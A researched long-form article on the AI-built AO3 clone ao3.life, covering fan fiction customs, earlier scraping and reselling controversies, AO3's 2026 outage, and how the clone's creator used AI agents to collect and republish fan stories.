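# The AI-built AO3 clone that sold fan writers' stories as audiobooks

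## Fan fiction, AO3 and how its writers share their work

Archive of Our Own, or AO3, is the largest free archive of fan fiction. Its owner, a non-profit called the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), shut it down on 29 October 2026 after a security incident and brought it back on 15 November. During the shutdown, somebody with no link to either put up a site called ao3.life. The creator used AI agents to collect copies of fan stories, republished them without the writers' consent and charged for AI-narrated audiobooks. The site closed after about a day, when writers had sent more than 2,000 takedown requests asking it to remove their work. The creator gave that figure in an apology quoted by Cole (2026) in *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It*.

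AO3's stories are free to read, but many writers objected to seeing theirs on ao3.life. Their reasons concern what fan writers expect when they post a story online and the controls AO3 gives them over it.

### What fan fiction is

Fan fiction means stories by fans that use the characters or settings of existing books, films, shows or games, or that feature real celebrities. Fans call it "fanfic" or "fic" for short. Examples in AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* include a superhero film retold from the civilians' viewpoint and a published novel retold with a zombie apocalypse. The scholarly article *Digital fanfic in negotiation* defines fan fiction as an "unauthorized rewriting or adaptation" of popular stories. It is unauthorised because the writer has not asked the studio or novelist for permission, and it is legally unclear whether they need to.

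Fan fiction is much older than the internet. Macy, in *Fandom's lighthouse in a sea of censorship*, traces it back to 1893, when Arthur Conan Doyle killed off Sherlock Holmes and readers began to publish their own Holmes stories. Later fans circulated fic in amateur magazines called fanzines. In 1981 Lucasfilm wrote to the publishers of *Star Wars* fanzines that they could continue if they printed nothing pornographic. Fans then began posting stories on websites owned by other people, who could delete them. FanFiction.Net, an archive older than AO3, purges adult stories and has banned whole genres. Wattpad, a commercial site, removed LGBT stories based on the *Warrior Cats* children's books after parents complained.

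### Why fans built their own archive

Fans founded the OTW in 2007 partly because they worried about removals of this kind and about companies making money from fandom. One founder wrote in Open Rights Group's *Fandom* that start-ups kept trying to profit from fan networks. The OTW gave much the same account in an AO3 news post, adding that some services had disappeared while fan communities were still using them.

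The two worries are connected. According to the OTW, companies tended to welcome fan works while they needed to attract users and to prohibit some of them later, often with advertisers in mind. AO3 sells nothing, so it has no advertisers to please. Judd (2026), writing in *diva down*, a fan writer's newsletter, says AO3 is a non-profit by choice, so that it would never have to compromise over what it archived. Increment's *A frontend of our own* traces AO3's name to Virginia Woolf's remark that a woman needs money and a room of her own if she is to write fiction.

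The public could open accounts from 14 November 2009, the date that AO3 gives for its open beta, or public trial. At launch the archive held 6,598 works and had 347 accounts, by the figures that AO3 (2026) published when it finally dropped the beta label in April 2026. The first million works took until February 2014. Growth since then has been fast and is still speeding up. On 19 June 2026 AO3 (2026) announced 11 million registered users, only four months after the ten-millionth, and expected its 18-millionth work shortly. By late October, just before the shutdown, AO3's front page showed 12 million users and 18.82 million works in more than 83,250 fandoms. (A fandom is the body of fans around one book, show or band, and AO3 sorts works by it.)

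Anyone can read most of these works without an account, so page views are probably a better guide to the size of the audience. In *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return*, Keaten (2026) reported OTW figures of nearly 40 billion page views for 2025, or roughly 110 million a day. AO3 (2025) counted 34 billion for 2024.

Volunteers do most of the work of running AO3, including writing code, sorting tags, translating and answering complaints. Donations cover the costs and have recently paid for some contractors. AO3 carries no advertising and sells no user data. Nobody checks stories before they appear, but a small committee of volunteers looks into whatever users report.

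### Posting a story and hearing back

A new writer needs a free account, which AO3 issues through an invitation queue, and a name to write under, which by fandom custom is usually a pseudonym. AO3 accepts explicit stories and fiction on any subject that is legal in the United States, so a pseudonym can help a writer avoid awkward conversations with family or employers. But a writer who wants a copy removed from another platform may find it hard to prove that the pseudonym is theirs.

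Writers can save an unfinished story on the site as a draft, which readers cannot see, and AO3 asks them to do this instead of posting empty placeholders. Many publish long stories chapter by chapter, and readers who subscribe get an email when a new chapter goes up.

Readers can respond with comments or with kudos, a one-click sign of approval. Writers can delete or freeze any comment on their stories, hold comments for approval, or block them from people without accounts. These small responses matter a lot to writers, even as the reward for a novel-length work. Judd gets an automated email when people have come across one of Judd's stories, and writes that "there is literally no greater dopamine hit", but writers get no such email when people find a copy on another site.

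The writer also keeps control of the text. They can correct a chapter years after posting it, or delete the whole story. They can also "orphan" it, which cuts its link to their account but leaves it online. Other users may not repost a deleted story on AO3 without the writer's explicit permission, even if they credit the writer in full.

### The download button and the archive lock

Every story has a download button. Minkel (2026), in *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions*, lists accessibility needs and a preference for e-readers or paper among readers' reasons for using it. Until the shutdown, the button offered five formats, including EPUB, an e-book format that most phones and e-readers can open without an internet connection.

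The OTW has known for years that copyists can use the download button as easily as readers can. In April 2015, after fans reported that a site called Ebooks Tree was charging for access to AO3's download files, AO3 (2015) publicly discussed possible defences. Its team already limited how many files anyone could download and how fast. It also used a robots.txt file, a standard notice asking bots to stay away from parts of a site, which bots can ignore. The team rejected the next step up, a CAPTCHA, which is a test meant to let people through and stop bots, because such tests cause trouble for people with visual, hearing or cognitive disabilities and for those who are not fluent in English. It kept the download button despite the risk of copying, because removing it would have hurt readers with little internet time or only a phone.

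Writers who want less exposure can use the archive lock, a privacy setting that shows a work only to logged-in users. It hides the work from search engines and from bots without an account. But accounts are free, 12 million exist, and the 2015 post conceded that a determined thief could register one for a bot. In a later statement on AI, AO3 recommended the lock but promised only "some protection against large-scale scraping".

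The bigger limitation is that the lock, like the edit and delete buttons, works only on AO3. Suppose a reader saves a story as an EPUB in March. The writer rewrites the ending in April, locks the story in May and deletes it in June. The reader still has the March version, and so does anyone they sent it to. One writer quoted by Cole had locked all their work on AO3, found all of it on the clone ao3.life anyway, and complained on the social network Bluesky that "I as the author have 0 control". It is unclear whether those copies dated from before the lock or came from somebody with an account, but no AO3 setting could affect them either way.

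### Scraping, AI agents and vibe coding

Passing one EPUB to a friend does little harm, but scraping uses a program to collect content from web pages or files automatically and in bulk. The OTW slows scrapers by limiting the rate of requests, and its volunteers watch the traffic for signs of abuse. They do not try to block all scraping, because search engines, academic researchers and fans who back up stories to the Wayback Machine (a public archive of old web pages) rely on the same techniques. In its statement on AI, the OTW admits that there is no way to take back a copy once somebody has made it.

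An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, such as a web browser. An ordinary scraper relies on code written for a particular site's layout, so it breaks when the layout changes. An agent can start from a loose instruction, look for likely sources, and work out how to read each one.

Vibe coding means making software by telling an AI what you want and letting it write most of the code. It lets one person put up a working website quickly, without much programming skill. Minkel uses the term for the mirror sites that appeared during the outage. A mirror site offers copies of another site's content. AO3 was offline by then, so the people behind the mirrors had to rely on copies that already existed elsewhere.

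### Why most fan writers refuse payment

AO3 has a strict ban on commerce. Writers may not ask for tips or link to Patreon or Ko-fi, two sites where people support artists with money. They may not mention that paying supporters elsewhere get chapters a week early, or thank a patron for the money. Readers may not leave a comment suggesting that a writer set up a tipping page. In answer to a question about apps, AO3 says that charging for access to works on the site or copying them to sell also breaks its rules.

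These rules match a custom that most fan writers would follow anyway, partly out of legal caution. The characters belong to somebody else, and US courts consider, among other things, the effect on the market for the original when they decide whether a borrowing is lawful "fair use". Knight First Amendment Institute's *Gift Logic* traces the custom partly to this test, because fans hoped to stay within fair use by not selling their stories. How much legal risk remains is debatable. *Digital fanfic in negotiation* mentions a few cease-and-desist letters to fan writers in the twentieth century, and argues that media companies have since realised that there are too many writers to prosecute. But those companies have learned to tolerate free stories and might well object to a shop that sells them, so a writer who finds their story being sold by somebody else has reason to be nervous.

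Caution cannot be the whole explanation, though, as *Fifty Shades of Grey* shows. E. L. James's bestseller began as fan fiction about the vampire novel *Twilight*. So little of *Twilight* remains in the published book that copyright almost certainly didn't prevent its sale, but James had still broken the fan community's rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes this as a sign of fandom's strength as a gift economy, an anthropologists' term for societies in which goods change hands outside a market. Fans give stories away, and the proper return is a thoughtful comment or perhaps a story of one's own. AO3 has a gift feature that lets writers dedicate a work to a friend for a birthday or to a stranger in an organised exchange.

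The same custom applies to audio. Fans record themselves reading fan stories aloud and share these "podfics" the same way they share the stories. On AO3, a podfic needs the permission of the story's writer, and crediting the writer is not enough. Some writers give permission in advance in a note on their profile. Others have to be asked individually, and no reply counts as a refusal. Audiobooks of fan fiction therefore existed before ao3.life, but ao3.life charged for them and did not ask the writers' permission.

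The custom leaves an enormous body of popular fiction that its writers will not sell, and outsiders have wanted to profit from it. Fansplaining's *The Endless Appetite for Fanfiction*, an essay on the events of 2024, lists both "AI grifters" and traditional publishers among them. The OTW can do little for a writer whose story turns up for sale on another site, because it does not own the stories on AO3. Each writer has to ask the site to remove the copy.

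## Earlier attempts to scrape and sell fan fiction, 2023 to 2025

Fan writers had been sending requests like these for years before ao3.life appeared. In a May 2023 statement, *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, the OTW recommended the archive lock and admitted that AO3 could neither block every scraper nor get copies back. It also refused to make exceptions to its limits for researchers or anyone else who wanted to build datasets.

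Fans had asked for answers because of AI training. On 1 December 2022, a Reddit user described testing whether Sudowrite, an AI writing tool, had learned from fan fiction. The user typed in a sentence about a man called Steve and the social balance between "alphas and omegas", according to *AI Generated Content*, a page on Fanlore, the fan-history wiki that the OTW also runs. Sudowrite's continuation included characters called Tony and Bucky, so it had apparently taken Steve for Steve Rogers, Marvel's Captain America. Alphas and omegas belong to the Omegaverse, an often erotic genre that fan writers developed. UBC Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* notes that the genre's vocabulary rarely appears outside fan sites.

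The test was good evidence of training on fan fiction, though it could not show which site the stories came from. The OTW then found that AO3 was in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that AI companies use for training. That December, the OTW added code to ask Common Crawl not to scrape AO3 again. It also started blocking some AI-related bots during 2023, according to AO3's February 2024 release notes.

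Many fans thought the OTW's position on consent was too weak. Its legal committee had told the US Copyright Office that writers should be able to opt out of AI training sets, but fans replying to the statement wanted companies to ask permission first. One pointed out that an opt-out leaves all the work to the writers, many of whom don't know that anyone has copied their work, and some of whom have died.

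Others were angrier that AO3 would keep accepting stories made with AI, and Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?* reported that writers were threatening to pull their work. The OTW's defenders answered that nobody could reliably tell AI prose from human prose, so a ban would catch writers who hadn't used AI. The UBC article also mentions one commenter's objection that fan writers themselves build on other people's work without permission, and that stricter copyright might hurt them too.

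Few writers went to court. Betsy Rosenblatt, who chaired the OTW's legal committee, thought that fan writers could claim copyright but that many lacked the money or the legal knowledge. Some protested through an event called Knot in My Name, in which they posted as much Omegaverse fiction as they could in the hope of corrupting the models.

### Training, datasets and resale

Scraping is only a way of getting the text, and what somebody does with the text next matters a good deal to the writer. Fans often call all of this scraping, or simply theft.

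When a company trains a model on a story, it uses the text to adjust the model's internal numbers so that the model predicts the next word better. The model can sometimes reproduce passages, but it does not store the story as a file. The writer usually cannot find out whether a company used the story, and has no web page to report.

Publishing a dataset puts the stories themselves online, usually in large compressed files meant for programmers. Few people would read fiction that way, but anyone who downloads the files can train a model on them, study them, or turn them back into a website. A writer whose stories are in the dataset can at least ask the host to remove the files.

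Reselling means charging readers for a story as a book, a subscription or an audiobook. It doesn't involve training an AI model, and a seller who wants one popular story doesn't need a scraper, because AO3 has a download button. Writers are more likely to notice reselling than the other uses, because sellers have to advertise.

### Bound books on Etsy

In early 2024, sellers upset fan writers by taking popular stories from AO3, having them printed and bound, and listing them on Etsy, an online marketplace best known for crafts. 404 Media's *Fanfiction Community Rocked By Etsy Sellers Turning Their Work Into Bound Books* reported that the books cost more than $100 each, with an average price of around $149. Several of the shops had hundreds of five-star reviews, and one mostly sold bamboo and rattan handicrafts. Some sellers also made books to order for buyers who sent a link to a story and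 a cover design.

Writers of "Dramione" stories, which pair Draco Malfoy with Hermione Granger from *Harry Potter*, were the most affected by these sales. The best-known case was *Manacled* by SenLinYu, which was the second-most-read work on AO3 at the end of 2024. According to Fanlore's *2024 Harry Potter Fanbinding Controversy*, people sold bound copies and EPUB and PDF files of it throughout 2023, though the original was free to read. SenLinYu asked readers to report the sellers, but demand kept growing, partly because readers were recommending the stories on TikTok.

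The writers did not object to bookbinding itself. Many fans bind favourite stories by hand as a hobby, and SenLinYu allowed it for personal use. Another Dramione writer, LovesBitca8, let people pay a binder if the money covered only materials and postage. Some Etsy sellers said they charged no more than this, but LovesBitca8 told 404 Media that a seller would probably have to itemise the costs to show it, and did not believe the Etsy shops did. According to Fansplaining, many of the supposed hand-binders were ordering cheap print-on-demand books and marking them up. The real hobbyists, who mostly shared the writers' dislike of selling, then got caught up in the accusations.

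Etsy's rules forbid copyright infringement, and the company had opened a reporting portal in 2022. It told 404 Media that a human reviews every report and that it had removed about 1.1 million listings over intellectual property in 2022. Writers found reporting slow and mostly useless. LovesBitca8, by then a published author, called reporting a drain on time and left most of it to readers. Etsy did remove the shops that 404 Media asked about, but only after the reporter sent links, and new sellers kept appearing.

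Several writers decided that the only way to stop the trade was to take their stories down. Onyx Elm announced that they were deleting everything they had written, blaming the "seemingly unstoppable monetization of fandom". Popverse reported that gillianeliza was withdrawing a story because sellers wanted hundreds of dollars for it. SenLinYu announced that *Manacled* would also come down, ahead of a commercially published version in 2025. The deletions did not affect copies that people had already bought, but new readers could no longer find the free versions on AO3.

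### AI narration: Lore.fm and WordStream

In May 2024 an app called Lore.fm offered to read fan fiction aloud in a synthetic voice. Its makers advertised it as "Audible for AO3", after Amazon's audiobook service. Unlike ao3.life, it did not need its own catalogue, because listeners pasted in a link to a story and got an audio stream a few minutes later. Fanlore's *Lore.fm* records that some fans were pleased to have more audio. Others complained that writers would have to opt out, the same objection fans had made to the OTW's position on training. The app opened to people with invitation codes on 16 May, and the next day its makers announced that they would withdraw it because of the backlash.

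WordStream, which came to light that December, was much closer to ao3.life. It was a website and app marketed as the "Netflix of audiobooks". Cliff Weitzman, who ran it, is also the chief executive of Speechify, whose software reads text aloud in AI voices. Easter Kingston, a writer in the *Supergirl* fandom, found the site on 22 December while searching for the title of one of her stories.

In *SO HERE IS THE WHOLE STORY (SO FAR)*, Kingston (2024) described finding the full text of a fan fiction story on WordStream. Visitors could read half of the first chapter before they had to pay, and a link led to an app with an AI-narrated version. In *Hundred of Fics Stolen by A.I. Scraper for Profit*, the blogger J. D. Riley noted that WordStream quoted its prices by the day, which made it hard to see that it cost far more than a Netflix subscription.

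It is unclear how many stories WordStream took. Kingston wrote of thousands and a later petition cited hundreds, but neither figure was based on the whole catalogue. Kingston guessed that Weitzman's software had picked finished stories with several thousand kudos by writers who were still active. WordStream also used AI to make covers, genre labels and some of the summaries, often badly. The cover for one romance between two men showed a man and a woman. The evidence doesn't support Kingston's conclusion that the AI could now use the stories to generate its own text. A model can summarise a story without training on it, and nothing Kingston found shows that WordStream trained one.

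Weitzman replied the next day in comments on Tumblr and Reddit, which he later deleted, so his arguments are known mainly from his critics' accounts. He said that he was dyslexic and wanted to make stories accessible, that the charges paid for better audio, and that he would honour any valid takedown notice. He also planned to let listeners tip the writers, although AO3 forbids writers to ask for tips. One Tumblr user asked what would happen to writers who never heard that WordStream had their work.

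Disabled fans responded to his point about accessibility. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanfiction Perpetrated by Cliff Weitzman, WordStream, Speechify* collects their replies. A blind writer called AO3 one of the most accessible sites on the internet. A dyslexic writer who subscribed to Speechify said its browser plug-in could already read fan fiction aloud. If so, people who needed audio could have it without WordStream copying the stories or charging for them.

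Kingston asked the OTW's legal team for help on the first night. She found the reply understandable but disappointing, and doubted that a few individual takedown requests would achieve much. She also did not want to give Weitzman her real name, which a formal notice would have required. So she posted about it on Reddit, and the story spread quickly. Within hours WordStream went offline, and when it came back that evening the fan fiction section was gone. Weitzman may have removed the section because of the outcry, but Kingston thought complaints to the web host or the number of visitors might have brought the site down first.

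WordStream had probably not deleted the stories, since people who had opened one before the outage could still reach it through their reading history in the app. In January 2025 a petition, *Stop WordStream From Stealing Our Works*, alleged that the stories were still on WordStream's servers and that a web search could find them. Several writers also told Kingston that WordStream still listed the books they had published independently and sold for a living.

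### The Hugging Face dataset

In April 2025 a user called nyuuzyou, who was not selling stories, posted the largest known copy of AO3 on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models and training data. The dataset held the full text of about 12.6 million works, according to nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*. That is two-thirds of the number of works on AO3 in October 2026.

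AO3 gives each work a number, and nyuuzyou had gone through the numbers from 1 to 63.2 million, saving whatever was public. Each entry included the story, its tags and date, and the writer's username. nyuuzyou's post announcing the dataset called it "the most expensive dataset I've created so far".

The collection contained only public works, so the archive lock had protected writers who were already using it. Many others locked their stories after hearing about the collection, but this could only protect against future scraping, and they lost comments from readers without accounts.

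AO3 was one of seven sites that nyuuzyou had scraped. PaperDemon, an art and writing community, broke the news on 15 April. It found 49,382 artworks and 2,950 pieces of writing by its own members in the scraped data. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* reports that all the datasets on Hugging Face had been deleted or disabled by 23 April because of takedown notices. The AO3 dataset's page showed 2,244 downloads in a month. Some people may have downloaded it more than once, but it is very unlikely that nyuuzyou had the only copy.

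According to Mizrach (2025), in *Ellipsus Digest*, the OTW sent a takedown notice for AO3's stories, and the uploader, nyuuzyou, responded with a counter-notice. AO3's *DMCA Policy* explains that anyone who files a counter-notice is declaring themselves willing to defend the copying in court. A week later, nyuuzyou had heard nothing. In the meantime, nyuuzyou had uploaded the files to ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and to a personal website based in Russia. The ModelScope copy was gone within hours, but the one on the personal site stayed up.

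Some fans thought that an American notice would have no effect in China or Russia. They suggested telling the authorities there that the files were full of LGBTQ and sexual content. The proposal was surprising from users of an archive that fans had founded partly to escape censorship, and it suggests that they saw few other options.

The dataset had defenders too. One Hugging Face user believed that the dataset was fair use and argued that the takedown notice was invalid because the OTW does not own the stories. The user was right about the ownership, but conceded that individual writers could send their own notices, and some did. Another user thought that fans had picked the wrong target. Big AI companies had been scraping the web for years without saying what they took, and this user thought the protest would hurt only small developers who relied on what others shared. An AO3 writer answered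 that large companies might be able to ignore piracy, but that each of these stories was one person's unpaid work, whose author had chosen where to post it.

Fans also wanted AO3 to do more. On 24 April somebody started a petition called *Make AO3 Hire Coders to Prevent AI Scraping of Stories* (2025). More coders probably could not have solved the problem, since nyuuzyou had collected pages that AO3 shows to every visitor. In a reminder about passwords in its May newsletter, AO3 said it had not had a data breach. The newsletter did not mention the dataset.

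### What was left by autumn 2026

Hugging Face could disable its own page, but it could not recall the files that people had downloaded. Besides nyuuzyou's dataset, another compiler had published a catalogue of about 13 million AO3 works, with tags and identifying numbers but no story text. Its description lists training AI language models as one of its purposes. All of these copies could be used even if AO3 was offline.

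Fan writers had learned how to file complaints before WordStream appeared. A group called Project Copy Knight had already been getting AI "audiobooks" of AO3 stories removed from YouTube, and Kingston borrowed its methods. During the WordStream affair, a Reddit user wrote a guide to filing notices, though it had mixed results. Other fans worked out which companies WordStream relied on and complained to its domain registrar and to Apple, which carried the app. One fan advised telling Apple about the explicit stories because they thought Apple would act faster on pornography than on copyright.

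By the time of the Hugging Face dataset, writers needed almost no legal knowledge to report a scrape. Artfol, an art site that nyuuzyou had also scraped, published instructions covering each step from opening a Hugging Face account to pressing the "Report" button, with a polite message to paste in. Fans had also become quicker to suspect AI of any kind. In the summer of 2026, The Verge's *The fanfiction community is at war with AI — and itself* described a campaign to expose fan writers who used AI, with detection methods that could easily lead to false accusations.

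These efforts still depended on writers finding the copies. During the WordStream affair, Kingston advised writers to search the web for a story's title, their username and the name of the site together. This works well when a seller keeps the title and username, as WordStream did, but it doesn't help with a compressed file of thousands of stories, whose contents a search engine is unlikely to index.

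## AO3 goes offline and readers pool their copies

Until the end of October 2026, few readers needed a copy of the archive, because the stories were free on AO3 itself. Then AO3 went offline for more than two weeks, and many readers wanted copies.

### From "maintenance" to a security incident

At 07:13 UTC on Thursday 29 October, just after midnight in California, the Organization for Transformative Works (2026) wrote on its status page that AO3 was "down for maintenance". Another company hosts that page, so it stays up when AO3 is down. At 09:03 the organization added that the work would take at least 12 hours. Visitors to AO3 itself saw the same explanation, according to *A fan fiction site got hacked. Its users are panicking* (Brown, 2026).

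At 17:41 the estimate rose to about two weeks, possibly four. The OTW hoped to bring AO3 back sooner with some features missing, but warned that it might then have to take the site down again for a while.

It gave no reason for the change, and for nearly eight hours people could only guess. At 21:18 UTC, *Fan fiction website AO3 is down* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the data was apparently intact and the cause still unknown. Some users suspected a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, because several other sites had gone offline that week to fix it. According to *‘Wake Up Call’* (Cole, 2026), an OTW representative ruled this out because AO3 runs on different software.

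At 01:27 UTC on 30 October, about 18 hours after the first notice, the OTW wrote that it had "detected evidence of a security incident" earlier that day. It did not describe the evidence or make clear whether the discovery came before or after it took AO3 offline. Some headlines soon called the incident a hack, a word the OTW did not use. The OTW has still not published the cause.

The OTW also said in its statement that neither it nor anyone else had deleted anything, so works, bookmarks and kudos were all safe. It did not think that anyone had stolen the user database, but could not rule that out. The database holds usernames, email addresses, IP addresses (which identify an internet connection) and hashed passwords.

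Hashing turns a password into a scrambled string through a calculation that is very hard to reverse. When somebody logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored string, so it never needs to keep the password itself. A thief who has the strings can still hash a long list of common passwords and look for matches, which works well against weak passwords. The thief can then try the same email address and password on other sites, so the OTW advised people to change their password anywhere else they had used it, though they could not yet change it on AO3.

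AO3 does not collect real names. The OTW keeps its donor records in a separate system that it never links to AO3, and it said those records had not been exposed. This was good news for donors but perhaps less comforting for writers who had kept their pseudonym secret, because many email addresses contain a real name.

The OTW promised another update when it had more information. It next updated its status page on 6 November, after ao3.life had opened and closed.

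### The attack of July 2023

AO3's users had been through outages before. The best known began on 10 July 2023, when a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack flooded the site's servers with traffic. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. It demanded $30,000 in Bitcoin and threatened to continue the attack for weeks, according to Gizmodo, but AO3 was back in little more than a day.

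Fanlore's *2023 OTW DDOS Attack* says the outage lasted 30 hours. It also quotes the OTW's technical report, which gives about 28 hours, from 11:48 UTC on 10 July to 15:42 the next day. The OTW's systems team, six volunteers at the time, made the repairs around their day jobs. They set up protection through Cloudflare, a company that filters out hostile traffic, but more attacks followed over the next two months.

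Minkel describes the 2023 outage as the longest known before 2026. That may not be quite right, because the Daily Dot covered another that lasted "less than two days", which could mean more than 30 hours. In 2026, AO3 was offline for 17 days, about fourteen times as long as in 2023.

A DDoS attack can keep visitors out without the attacker getting into the site's systems, so the OTW could let people back in once it could filter the traffic. In 2026, however, the OTW had to work out what had happened inside AO3 and make changes before it could safely reopen the site.

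The warning of a long wait probably affected readers more than the cause did. In 2023 fans passed the time by posting stories in the comments on Downdetector, a site where people report outages, and by writing fan fiction about the attack. Minkel remembers people joking during these shorter outages because everyone expected AO3 back the next day. A wait of two to four weeks gave people a reason to build a replacement and the time to do it, whereas AO3 would have returned from a shorter outage before a replacement was ready.

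### "A sign from the universe to go to bed"

The first reactions mixed jokes with what Minkel took to be real panic. In *AO3 Is Down for TWO TO FOUR WEEKS! AHHHHHH!*, Rusak (2026) declared a "fandom emergency" and hoped that readers had saved some stories on their phones. One person opened a Reddit thread with "I don't think I'm going to survive this outage". Judd, who uses AO3 every day, wrote on 31 October that the news had "hit the internet like a shockwave", and suggested that anyone with nothing to read donate to the OTW.

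AO3 also closed at a bad time for writers, with three days left in Kinktober, an annual October event in which people write erotic stories to a daily prompt. One writer told Cole that she had been hurrying to finish a story for Kinktober and Halloween. On the Wednesday night, she was reading someone else's story when she pressed "next chapter" and got the maintenance message, which she took at first as "a sign from the universe to go to bed". She planned to keep writing and have extra chapters ready when AO3 returned.

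Other writers looked for somewhere else to post. Selkie Myth moved a serial to Space Battles, another site that hosts fan fiction, because the story was due to end during the outage. Sufficient Velocity, a similar site, welcomed AO3's users with a banner and reported a big influx of guests. Wattpad offered its support on X and got mostly hostile replies. According to Judd, Wattpad had tightened its rules on what people could post a couple of months earlier, and some of its users had left for AO3.

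Moving was harder for writers in the middle of a long story. A writer called Ren had two in progress, including a *Pokémon* story of 130,000 words, and had posted them only on AO3. Ren could have put the next chapter on Tumblr, but new readers there couldn't have read the earlier ones. Some writers shared links to their working documents instead. Ren decided against it, because "my draft files aren't exactly presentable", and expected to leave both stories on hold.

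AO3 normally deletes unpublished drafts after 30 days, so people worried that they would lose work they could not log in to save. The OTW wrote on 6 November that it was trying to prevent this.

Many people concluded that they should keep copies of stories. One writer planned to go back to FanFiction.Net to save and print old favourites, which she called "the ancient/sacred texts". The outage had reminded her that "things can vanish in the blink of an eye", through a crash, a hack or a writer's decision to delete. She advised readers to leave kudos and comments on stories they loved, and to consider downloading them.

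JSA Lowe, a fandom scholar who was watching the early reactions, told Minkel that some writers hoped readers would remember their "panicky desolation" the next time they could leave a comment. But readers were mostly thinking about how to get the stories back.

### Folders, old web pages and the first mirrors

Many readers turned first to the Wayback Machine. *What Happened to AO3?* (Prada, 2026) reports that the demand began to strain the Internet Archive, the non-profit that runs it. The Wayback Machine was a sensible place to look for a story if the reader had its address, but it was a poor substitute for AO3 as a library. It has only the pages that people or programs have saved, as they were when saved, and readers cannot use AO3's tag filters there to find, say, every finished story about one couple.

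The other source was readers' own downloads. People had used AO3's download button for years, and together they had saved a great many stories to their phones, laptops and e-readers. According to Minkel, some of them started pooling these files in shared Google Drive folders within hours of the shutdown.

A shared folder takes minutes to set up. Someone uploads the stories they have and lets anyone with the link open the folder. They can also let other people add files. They post the link where fans of the same book or band will see it, and those fans add their own downloads. Cole found people sharing such links on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service. Prada adds that fans made pages listing links to many folders, and compares swapping PDFs to fans of the band Phish trading concert tapes. By 31 October, Judd had also seen survival guides, story-sharing groups and spreadsheets.

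Most people involved probably saw this as much like lending a friend a book. They weren't charging, and many must have expected to stop when AO3 came back. Many writers still disliked it, and the argument over the folders continued after the outage ended.

The folders were also inconvenient for readers, who might have to go through a long list of files to find a particular story. A mirror site could solve this by putting the copies on web pages with a search box. Minkel dates the first mirrors to the second day of the outage.

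### What writers could no longer control

Meanwhile, writers could not log in to AO3 to lock, correct or delete their stories. Cole points out that after the Hugging Face scrape they had at least been able to lock their work against further scraping, which they couldn't do in the first days of the 2026 outage. Locking would have made little difference to the copies in circulation, though, since almost all of them had been taken from the site before 29 October.

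The shutdown made it much harder for writers and readers to communicate. Readers could no longer check writers' profiles for permission notes or ask in a comment. Someone who uploaded an old file could not easily check whether the writer had since changed or withdrawn the story. Writers with followers on Tumblr or Bluesky could object there, but those active only on AO3 had lost their only way to reach readers.

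The folders also made the copies available to scrapers, which cannot reach an EPUB on a reader's phone. By uploading thousands of private copies and posting the folder links in public, readers had unintentionally let anyone download them in bulk, including somebody running a program that collects every such folder it can find.

The creator of ao3.life did this around 1 November. In the apology Cole quotes, the creator wrote that AI agents had been searching the internet for "all drives, scrapes, and sources". "Drives" almost certainly means Google Drive folders like these, while "scrapes" suggests older collections such as the Hugging Face dataset. That dataset alone was far bigger than anything readers could have pooled by hand in three days, so the creator could probably have filled a website without the folders. But it dated from early 2025 and contained no locked stories. Readers with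 accounts could download newer and locked work until the shutdown, and the folders were an obvious place for the agents to find it.

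## How ao3.life was built and what it sold

In an apology posted on the site, the creator of ao3.life wrote that they had seen people passing around links to shared drive folders and reading old pages on the Wayback Machine, and thought "a nice UI [user interface] and a searchbar" would help. They also wanted something to read, and called the job "partially a nerdsnipe", programmers' slang for a problem so interesting that a technical person drops everything else to work on it.

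Journalists could look at the site's pages while it was up. The only source for what happened behind those pages is the creator's own account, given in a technical summary, a short FAQ and some replies to Reddit users, which the creator added below the apology.

### Forty hours

In one of those replies, the creator wrote that they had started about 40 hours earlier, when they registered the web address. According to Cole, ao3.life went down on the evening of Monday 2 November, so the creator probably began on Sunday 1 November, the fourth day of AO3's outage. The site was public for about 24 of the 40 hours, which leaves roughly 16 for building the first version.

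The creator first used AI agents on 40 virtual machines to find stories. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, and anyone with a payment card can rent dozens from a hosting company within minutes. With 40, the agents could search for, download and convert files in parallel. The creator has not said how many agents there were or which AI model they used.

The creator said the agents found drive links on X and datasets on Hugging Face and Kaggle, another data-sharing site. The creator ended that sentence with "I believe", so they apparently weren't certain what their agents had collected. They also wrote that they hadn't realised the files included writers' drafts. That is a drawback of giving this kind of job to agents, because the creator could fill a library without opening any of the folders. Someone who opened them one at a time would eventually notice an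 unfinished chapter with notes in the margin, and might wonder whether the writer meant it to be public.

The files came in a mix of formats, and the creator's system converted them to EPUB where it could. One program could then extract the title, tags and summary that AO3 includes in each download. The creator stored these details in Meilisearch, a ready-made search program. Its index, like the one at the back of a book, lists which stories have which tags and words. A visitor looking for a particular couple could get results almost immediately because Meilisearch searched the index without opening any e-books.

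This solved the main problem with the folders and made ao3.life feel familiar to people who missed AO3's tags. The site also showed kudos, but the creator told a Reddit user that the counts had come with the copied stories. They were old totals from AO3, so the writers had no way of knowing that anyone was reading their work on the clone.

The creator ran two copies of the site, with a program in front that sent visitors to whichever copy was working. Web developers often do this so that they can update one copy while visitors use the other. On ao3.life, the copies kept failing because too many people were visiting. Visitors saw a message that the site was updating, when one copy had actually gone down and the program was switching to the other.

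### Packing e-books into bundles

Storing the e-books was hard because there were so many. *What sites are scraping AO3 stories?* (Bartolome, 2026) cites the wiki Fanlore for a total of 15,831,236 works on ao3.life by 2 November. The creator's apology gives no total. Such an exact number probably came from a counter on the site, and nobody has published an independent count. For comparison, AO3 listed 18.82 million works shortly before the shutdown.

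The creator kept the files on an S3 server, a type of online storage sold by Amazon and other companies. The storage service limited how quickly they could upload files, and under that limit many small files would take far longer to upload than a few large ones containing the same amount of data. So the creator packed 200 to 300 EPUBs into each file. If Fanlore's total is right and every work became an EPUB, this cut the number of uploads from 15.8 million to between 53,000 and 79,000.

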